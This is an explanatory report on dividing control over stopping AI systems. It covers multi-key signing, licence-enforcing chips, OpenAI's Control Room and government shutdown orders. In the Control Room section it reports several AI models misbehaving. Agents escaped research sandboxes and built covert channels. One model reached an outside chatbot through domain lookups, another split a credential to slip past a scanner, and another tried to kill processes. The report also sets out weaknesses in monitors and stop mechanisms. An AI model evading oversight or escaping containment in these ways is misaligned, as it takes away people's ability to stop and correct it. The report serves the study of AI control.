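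Counting keys is therefore a poor test of whether control is split. A better test is to list, for each key, every person, company and computer system that could use it or make its holder use it. That includes the holder's employer, anyone who can reset or replace the key, and anyone to whom the holder has ever lent it. The figure that matters is the smallest number of separate parties who could together reach the threshold. For Ronin, that number was nominally five, but counting by organisation it was two, and after November 2021 it was one. The same list also shows how few parties could block an action.

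The root key does better on this test, though not as well as its seven-person rule suggests. ICANN controls the buildings and employs the guards. A locksmith got through a safe in two days, the crypto officers' cards are in the building, and their PIN is public. ICANN's management could probably sign something without the outsiders if it were determined to. It could hardly keep this secret, given the cameras, the numbered tamper-evident bags and the crypto officers who would find their boxes drilled at the next ceremony. The outsiders are therefore a strong defence against secret abuse, but less effective against open seizure. Both buildings are also in the United States, so having a crypto officer in Tanzania would give only limited reassurance to a foreign government worried about US interference.

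This difference matters for a data centre. Outside key holders who would be certain to find out about a forbidden training job may deter a company from running one secretly. Discovery wouldn't stop a government that seizes the building openly, so protecting against that requires keeping enough keys where the government can't reach them.

### Bybit: three signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, by deceiving the people who held its signing keys rather than stealing the keys. Bybit's staff were making what they took to be a routine transfer out of a wallet that required three signatures, using a web page from Safe, a company that makes software for shared wallets. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine and altered the page so that it showed the signers the transfer they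 expected but sent their signing devices a different transaction. When the signers approved it, they gave the attackers control of the wallet, which the attackers then emptied. Five days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hacking activity that it calls TraderTraitor.

The signers were different people with separate devices, and as far as is known none of them was dishonest. But they all relied on the same page to see what they were signing. In the terms of the earlier error-rate example, this was a shared cause of failure. A higher threshold would not have removed it, because a fourth or fifth signer would have seen the same harmless-looking transfer on that page. The devices also showed the transaction, but in a technical form that is hard for a person to interpret.

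IANA's telephone check guards against this kind of substitution because the fingerprint reaches the room by a different route from the file. However, the check shows only that the request is the one Verisign sent. If somebody had corrupted the request inside Verisign before its staff read out the fingerprint, the fingerprint would still match. Bybit's signers would have needed a separate program, from a different supplier and on a separate machine, to translate the transaction into plain language.

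### What carries over to a decision made in minutes

Key holders might have only ten minutes to halt an AI system that is attacking other companies' computers. Requiring them to be independent of each other doesn't slow them down, because the designers settle that when they choose the holders. Their independence does need regular checking, because a temporary exception can outlast its purpose, as the Ronin permission did after it was granted as a favour in a busy month. Any delegation of a data centre key should therefore expire automatically.

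Key holders could check a stop order more easily than Bybit's signers could check their transaction. A cryptocurrency transaction can contain almost any instruction, but a stop order needs only a site, an action and a time, which a small device could show in plain words without relying on a web page. Judging whether the stop is justified is harder, and a telephone call about a fingerprint does not help with that. The holders would need evidence from more than one source, ready before the emergency began.

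The use of large pools of key holders carries over surprisingly well to AI data centres. Suppose each holder has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes at any hour. If there are two holders and both must act, they succeed 64% of the time. Requiring any two of three raises this to about 90%, and any three of seven to 99.5%. Three of seven is also safer against collusion. If each holder has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that there are enough dishonest holders to act together is 0.38% for three of seven, compared with 0.73% for two of three. The difficulty is finding seven qualified outsiders who will keep a device within reach at night.

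The root's remedies for a missing holder or a lost key are far too slow for a stop system, since they allow days for travel, 48 hours for an emergency key and a month for everyone to install it. Such a system would need deputies who already have working keys, and drills in which some holders deliberately don't answer. The monthly or quarterly meeting could still be useful, because the root already pairs a slow key with a fast one. A data centre's outside holders could meet in person, with cameras and auditors, to appoint the people on call and authorise their keys for the next three months. Those people could then act from anywhere. Verisign alone holds the root's fast key, but a data centre's on-call keys would have to be split as well, or one party would have control for all but a few hours of each quarter.

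## Chips that run only with signed permission

Requiring key holders' signatures controls a data centre only if its machines cannot work without those signatures. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed altering AI chips and their software so that a job starts only when every required party has signed it. The signers might include a government regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. Sastry and colleagues cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but they call their idea speculative and say that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

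Sastry and colleagues also warn about the power the scheme would give signers. It would prevent one company from taking a dangerous step alone, but any signer could block work that all the others considered safe. They note that even well-meant vetoes can obstruct the goals they were supposed to serve. Requiring only two of three signatures would prevent a single signer from blocking work alone.

Signers also need to know what they are approving, but the details of a training run are often trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company might prove that a planned run stays below a certain size without disclosing how its model works. According to Ansari's review, such proofs still take too much computation for large training runs.

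### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's embedded off-switch avoids the secrecy problem because the signers approve a chip rather than a job. The licence permits a certain amount of computation of any kind. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, enforce it separately across the chip. Each one works as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to a signing office, probably through the chip's owner.
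3. The office signs each nonce with its private key and returns the signatures as licences.
4. The block checks its licence against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the block carries out reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because each request contains a new number. The chance that the new number matches any already licensed is below 1 in 10²⁵.

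Each block does a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, so the chip's results are useless when the blocks stop. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie would mix several kinds of block in each chip, so that a single flaw could not unlock it. In one kind, which uses no cryptography, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits and gives the signing office a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the office has to supply the bits stored there. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one combination per second, that would take about a year.

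Petrie reports neither a prototype nor a simulation. Engineers have already designed signature checkers and random-number generators small enough for the purpose, but nobody has shown a working AI chip with thousands of them inside. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

### Adding more key holders

Petrie suggests protecting the private key from theft by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. He does not work out how, and there are at least three ways to do it.

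The simplest option for the chip is a joint signature, with each holder computing part of it. The block still checks one signature against one public key, so its circuit doesn't change. The holders could change a two-of-three rule to three-of-five by dividing the same key into new shares, provided enough of them destroy their old shares. But the signature doesn't show which holders took part.

Alternatively, the block could check a separate signature from each holder and count the valid ones. This leaves a record, but the manufacturer has to build every holder's public key into the circuit. A government that joined the scheme later would have no say over chips already made.

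The third way is to give different blocks on the same chip different keys. If half the blocks needed licences from one government and half from another, the chip would work only when both agreed. Each government could examine its own blocks, which might make the arrangement easier to trust. But this method can only require unanimous agreement, so it gives each party the kind of veto that Sastry and colleagues warn about.

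Petrie makes the public key permanent so that neither deception nor misconfiguration can make a chip accept a false one. ICANN can replace the internet's root key, though slowly, but nobody could replace the key in these chips. If thieves obtained enough shares to sign licences, they would always be able to license any chip with that key. This makes Petrie's precaution of using different keys for different batches much more important.

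A site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each needs 100 million signatures every time it renews its licences. People cannot approve these one by one, so each holder would run a computer that signs automatically until told to stop. Holders would then consent simply by leaving the computer running, and the chips would keep receiving licences even if the holders stopped paying attention. The scheme still protects against a severed cable or a stolen chip, but if the regulator is inattentive, it works no better than a scheme in which chips run until someone orders them to stop.

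### Hourly, daily or monthly licences

Petrie estimates that the nonces amount to about 10 kB of data but doesn't say what that covers. The figure is roughly consistent with one renewal of one chip, since a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB at one 16-byte (128-bit) nonce per block. Renewing 100,000 chips daily would send 1 GB a day at Petrie's figure, or 1.6 GB at 16 kB per chip. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would send 16 GB a day.

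The licences sent back are larger, adding 6.4 GB a day for chips with 1,000 blocks if each signature is 64 bytes, a common size. Traffic in both directions then averages less than one megabit per second, which an ordinary home connection could carry.

The data centre's owner may still dislike having data leave the building, and Petrie expects particular concern at sites with no internet connection. Nonces are random numbers, which look just like encrypted data, so a dishonest manufacturer could design blocks that send out secrets disguised as nonces. At 1.6 GB a day, leaking a 1,000 GB model would take 625 days, though hourly licences would shorten that to 26 days.

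The length of the licence period mainly affects how fast a refusal takes effect and how much work is lost during an outage at the signing office. The table below assumes that the site spreads its renewals evenly over time, that each licence covers one period of work at normal speed, and that chips resume as soon as the office does. It estimates the computation still possible after a refusal using Sastry and colleagues' figures for an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed and for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

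| Licence period | Longest run after a refusal | Computation after a refusal (training GPT-4 = 1) | Signatures per second | Work lost in a 6-hour outage | Work lost in a 3-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 0.003 | about 28,000 | 92% | 99% |
| One day | 1 day | 0.06 | about 1,200 | 12.5% | 83% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1.9 | about 39 | 0.4% | 5% |

With monthly licences, a company could train nearly two models of GPT-4's size after the holders refused. Daily licences reduce that to about a sixteenth of one such model, so they look like a reasonable compromise for preventing a forbidden training run. The outage figures are somewhat optimistic for training, because a job spread across the whole site can stall as soon as the first chips stop running.

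Renewing early would reduce the damage from outages. If each chip topped up its allowance to a full day when half a day remained, an outage of up to 12 hours would not stop any chips, and no chip could run for more than a day after a refusal. Backup signing offices would also help. If two offices must both sign and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, the site cannot renew for about 17 hours a year. If any two of three offices are enough, that falls to less than two minutes.

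None of these periods is short enough to halt an AI system that is attacking other computers. A site could add an ordinary stop order that takes effect at once, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that an owner can block any such message before it reaches the chip. The order would therefore depend on the owner's cooperation, but without it the chips would still stop when their licence expired.

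Petrie's licences also limit operations rather than hours. A chip running at half speed would take two days to use up a licence meant to last one day at full speed. This hardly matters for a ban on large training runs, because the total amount of computation stays the same. It matters more for an AI system that can do harm with little computation, because its operator could run it slowly to make the last licence last longer. A time limit would need a clock inside the chip that the owner could not tamper with.

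The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, every chip would need a new licence to work again, so even a site with monthly licences would stay offline if the signing office had failed too. On the other hand, briefly cutting the power would cancel the rest of a month's licence and force the owner to ask for consent again.

### Meters, rules and slower chips

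Other designs would need far fewer signatures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing system with one meter per chip instead of thousands of blocks. Each licence names its chip and has a serial number, so the owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. With one licence per chip, our 100,000-chip site would need only 100,000 signatures per renewal.

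The meter could count clock cycles, energy or the data passing between chips. Counting data between chips could restrict large training runs, which spread work over many chips, without restricting smaller jobs. Intel already uses a similar system commercially, selling licences that unlock certain features of its processors. If an owner defeats a chip's only meter, the licence no longer restricts that chip. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to remove this single point of failure.

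*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes enforcing rules on how chips are used, instead of just switching them on and off. Its design seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. That processor could, for example, limit the computation used to train any one model. The key holders would agree on the rule but would not need to see a company's secrets, because the processor would check each job privately.

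A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), specifies that the rules can change only if enough holders, named in advance, authorise the change. Different kinds of change could need different holders, and an update could alter who has to approve later ones. If a holder refuses to sign, the old rules stay in force and the chips keep running. A veto therefore does less damage than it would under a licence scheme, where it would block new work.

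That advantage disappears if chips also need regular updates to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that they might have to install one every three months. Anyone who must sign the updates could then shut down the chips by refusing to sign. As a remedy, the paper proposes permanent basic rights for chip owners, which would let a chip with expired rules still do harmless work, such as running in a small cluster or running models that the authorities had already approved. But mistakes in these rights would be hard to correct, because an owner who benefited from a loophole could decline the update that closed it.

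A processor that monitors only computation also cannot determine what the results are for. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The rules also could not bind a country that can make its own chips, because it could produce them without the second processor.

A chip without a valid signature could be slowed instead of stopped. Ansari describes one licensing proposal under which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to slow AI work while affecting a chip's other tasks much less. The method restricts the chip's memory system, for instance by reducing the fast memory available or delaying access to it.

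The Princeton researchers simulated this on a model of Nvidia's A100, an older data centre chip. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced the speed of language models by up to 80%. Reducing the fast memory slowed the models sharply when they processed prompts but barely when they generated answers. Delaying access mainly slowed the generation of answers, so slowing both stages would take more than one control. The speed settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 60 microseconds on an A100. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, generally slowed far less, although one also depended heavily on a restricted resource.

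An AI system running at a fifth of its normal speed can still do harm, but the key holders have five times as long to work out what it is doing. A false alarm is also less disruptive if it slows the chips than if it shuts them down. Ma and colleagues leave open who would trigger the slowdown and on what evidence. If the trigger is a signed message from outside, the owner could keep the chip at full speed by blocking the message. Having the chip slow down when its licence expires would solve this. A data centre could also let any one holder slow the chips but require two to halt them.

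### Time, trust and tampering

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware controls, and that getting enough of the chips into use would take another four years. A programme begun at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara and colleagues add that companies are meanwhile producing ever more chips without the controls.

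The usual reply is to start with weaker safeguards. Before designing the embedded version, Petrie proposed an off-switch that uses firmware (the software built into a device) and security features that chips already have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests adapting the network cards in existing servers and protecting the machines with locks, seals and cameras. These measures would be easier to defeat, but they could cover some chips already sold and would show whether regular renewals work in practice. The paper concedes that critics who think the full design would arrive too late may be right.

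Foreign buyers would have to trust the manufacturer not to add a secret way of unlocking the chips or shutting them down. Petrie proposes auditing the finished design, then taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them with it. If 1% of a large shipment had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors. Comparing chips with the design would also not reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had hidden in the design itself.

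The owner is also a possible attacker, with physical access to the chips for years. Attackers normally need to find only one weakness, but Petrie argues that his design would force them to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, and then do the same for thousands of other chips. That argument is persuasive for a secret group with limited time and money. Petrie treats a government that openly sets out to unlock its own chips as a harder case, and there is no prototype to test how well the design would resist one.

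Ansari argues that such hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable rather than impossible. Like the outsiders at the root key ceremonies, that standard deters secret abuse better than it deters open seizure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that erase their secret keys, and optionally destroy themselves, when they detect tampering. The paper keeps this mechanism separate from anything an outsider could reach over a network, to prevent remote sabotage.

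### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has rejected kill switches. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage foreign customers' trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. He distinguished kill switches from monitoring software that customers know about and agree to use.

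Sastry and colleagues share some of this worry, warning that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure. Split control partly addresses this risk, and Petrie's blocks have no "off" message for an attacker to forge. But an attacker could still shut down every chip by keeping enough signing offices offline for longer than a licence period. Reber's commercial argument is harder to answer, because customers who can buy chips without a foreign veto will usually prefer them.

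Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips. It and other companies had earlier objected that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they were outside the United States. It presented this as a measure against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

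The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who don't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software runs on the customer's servers, reads data without changing anything and reports to an Nvidia cloud service. It can therefore help show where a chip is, but it doesn't give Nvidia a way to switch the chip off.

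The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, is also about location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House of Representatives. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

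The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that also requires manufacturers to report suspected smuggling and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November 2026 the Senate had put the Act into its annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

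On 3 December the Act's sponsors got the last senator's approval they needed to include it in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland says the measure would require exported advanced AI chips to have either location tracking or a way to monitor stocks. Neither that description nor the committee's summary mentions an off-switch or a second key holder.

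Ansari's review mentions proposals to disable any chip that cannot prove where it is, which would turn a location check into an off-switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that whoever ran the timing servers could then shut down a particular chip by not answering it. The paper suggests letting chips accept answers from servers belonging to several countries, so that no country could do this alone.

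## A company's own stop system: OpenAI's Control Room

Petrie's chips are only a proposal, but OpenAI already runs a similar system in software, although it holds every key itself. On 9 November 2026 the company announced Control Room, a central service that has to authorise a research job before any of OpenAI's models will produce output for it. Each permission lasts seconds rather than hours or days, so a refusal takes effect much faster than it would with chip licences.

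### The July escape and two pauses

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in the company's cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure to get past the restrictions that kept them off the internet, and set up unauthorised ways of communicating. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the agents built their own message board, and that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counts the attack among 80 incidents that he says show a "loss of control".

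OpenAI responded by stopping much of its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused inference (running a model to produce output) for research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared jobs to resume one by one. The company also halted reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its own attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

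A second pause followed in September. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through domain-name lookups. A monitoring model detected the contact, and OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models until 1 October, then resumed with the models cut off from the internet.

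### How a job gets permission and loses it

Control Room can stop one job without stopping the rest. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) set out the steps:

1. A researcher's program registers a job with Control Room and receives a job ID. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must be tied to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do.
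2. Whenever the program needs output from a model, it sends a request with the job ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and only then produces the output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job ID as stopped. The researcher's program keeps running, but the engine refuses its requests.

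OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers constantly write and change their own programs, while the engines share a small amount of standard code. Keeping a stop mechanism away from the processes a model can reach also helps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. During one replay, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its part of the system. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the episode low in severity, but the command could also have killed a stop mechanism running among those processes.

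Refusing output also halts reinforcement learning, because that kind of training requires the model to keep producing new attempts, which are then scored. It wouldn't by itself halt the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, because that stage doesn't require the model to answer requests.

A stopped job can still do harm. If a model has already written and launched a program that attacks other computers, the program can keep running without further output from the model. The September incident suggests another gap, since Control Room can't refuse requests to a chatbot outside OpenAI's research systems. Cutting jobs off from the internet deals with both problems if the isolation holds.

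### Thirty-five seconds, after somebody decides

OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that a job's output will end within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj attributes the delay to a cache, a store of recent answers. Because there are so many requests, the engines briefly reuse a recent permission instead of fetching a new one, so a stopped job can get output until the stored permission expires. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

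A 35-second permission is about 2,500 times shorter than a daily chip licence. OpenAI can renew permission this often because it owns both the engines and the service that authorises them, and no outside office has to sign anything.

Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That allows up to an hour before anyone orders a stop, and Control Room's 35-second delay adds about 1% to it. If 1,200 agents each wrote 50 words a second, they would produce about 2 million words in 35 seconds and 216 million in an hour.

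Control Room can pause a training job without waiting out the half-hour allowed for staff to respond. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of models in training and can either raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. Automatic pauses should reduce missed stops but will probably cause more false ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how many more. CIOL points out that the company has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, how many of those stops followed false alerts, or any independent test of the system's speed.

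The monitors are also AI models, so they may share blind spots with the models they watch. When a scanner for login credentials blocked one OpenAI model, the model split a credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. OpenAI now monitors whole sequences of actions as well as single steps, and in its replays the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct. However, OpenAI built the safeguards partly from those same failures, so the replays are weaker evidence of how well they would catch new tricks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

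Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. A stop system is of little use for unmonitored jobs, and a company under commercial pressure would have an obvious reason to monitor fewer jobs or use monitors that need less compute.

### When Control Room itself fails

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models when the company announced the system, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

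An AI system that disabled the service would only cut off its own output, but a software fault or a saboteur could halt all the covered research at once. That risk is easier to accept in research than in a public service, because engineers can repeat an interrupted experiment, while a similar failure in ChatGPT would cut off customers around the world.

Control Room doesn't cover the systems that serve those customers. OpenAI told the public, in Raj's account, that these systems are more centralised and already have tools for taking a model down. The company therefore has some way of stopping its models both in research and in customer use, but Control Room's check before each answer applies only to research.

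### One company, however many people

Either a person or a monitoring system can order a stop. Raj and ETV Bharat both describe a job's path from registration to refusal, but neither mentions a second approver or explains who may restart a stopped job.

The rule for restarting a model matters as much as the rule for stopping it. In July, OpenAI described a safeguard for long-running models in which a monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This ends mistaken pauses quickly, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the work finished and may have misjudged the model from the start.

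Like a signing computer that issues chip licences automatically, Control Room keeps authorising a job until it receives an order to stop. If the overseer isn't paying attention, the job keeps running. Without a stop order, the machines stop only if Control Room itself fails and no longer authorises the job.

The Ronin theft suggests counting the separate parties behind the keys. Control Room has only one, because the people who start jobs, order stops and maintain the engines all answer to OpenAI's management. The system can restrain a runaway model or a careless researcher, but it can't restrain a chief executive who wants a stopped job to continue. It also offers little protection if somebody seizes the data centre, because whoever controls the servers could replace the software. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has argued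 that future AI infrastructure will need kill switches in the hardware itself.

The closest equivalent to a second key holder is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which formally controls the company. GRC Outlook's *The Guardian Of AI* (2025) describes it as a four-person panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with authority to delay or block the release of a dangerous model. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it will put safety decisions before financial ones.

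Power over releases would not have prevented the July attack, though. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI says the model behind it was internal and never on the market. There is also some reason to doubt how well a power held inside the organisation would survive a serious dispute. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was back within days.

### Outsiders who can look but not stop

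In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. ITPro describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
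- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check how its models behave after training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks involves authorising or stopping a job. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how little control an assessor has. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI also approves which staff may take part, and can request redactions of confidential material. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit given where the July attack came from.

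Transluce has some independent leverage. It takes no payment from OpenAI, controls the wording of its report and will disclose which requests for access the company refused. The board's safety committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. An assessor who found something alarming could therefore warn people with the power to block a release, but could not halt a job while they considered the warning.

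Critics say that even the assessors' ability to observe is too restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

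Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. ITPro reports that Apollo will see records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions. Those records could help outsiders judge how well the company's monitors and stop orders work, if Apollo is free to publish what they contain.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access. That would let them see more than Transluce can at OpenAI, but it wouldn't give them the power to stop a job.

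Adding an outside key to Control Room would be technically easier than adding one to a chip, because the system already identifies every job and can refuse it. OpenAI could keep the power to stop jobs on its own but need an outside assessor's agreement to restart one after a serious alert. The assessor would have to act only after a stop, and a slow answer would delay one job rather than the whole site. Staff might hesitate to stop a job that they knew would be hard to restart, so automatic stops would matter more. The assessor would also need to inspect the software regularly, because OpenAI could otherwise remove the second key with an update.

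## Government orders to shut down AI systems

OpenAI's managers hold every key to Control Room, but a government can also halt a company's models with a legal order. The US government did so in June 2026, when two Anthropic models went offline for everyone. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London have also considered powers specifically for AI emergencies. The two most detailed proposals, one American and one British, would each let a single member of the government order a shutdown.

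### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, that week. The company had kept Mythos to a small group of users because of cybersecurity fears, according to the Associated Press (2026).

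According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the safeguards. Anyone who used it could reportedly get the unrestricted model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it.

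The letter covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not separate them from its other users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions". A provider that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept the Americans connected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's note, advised AI companies to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

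The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick issued a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Anthropic then restored Mythos, the more powerful model, to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable, which ordinary customers had been using, stayed off until the government reversed the order. Both models were back on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

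Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually by naming particular buyers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

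The legal basis was also new. The letter relied on powers over emerging technology and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as long as the companies did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which the department would probably not need if it already had that power.

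Nobody outside the government had to approve the letter before it took effect, and the government did not publish it at the time. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding and that it was working to restore access. In practice, the quickest form of review was to persuade Commerce to reconsider its own order.

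The letter also required Anthropic to get the department's permission to serve foreign users, which it had not needed before 12 June. Anthropic's own staff switched the models off on the day the company received the letter, and the models stayed off until the department acted again. Because the company complied, the case gives no evidence of what happens when a company refuses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

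On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for such emergencies in the US House. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system.

The bill covers companies that offer advanced AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as advanced if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at ordinary cloud prices. The Secretary would revise these definitions every year.

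A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- cut off all its users
- suspend particular accounts, or a pattern of use that looks dangerous
- shut the system down completely.

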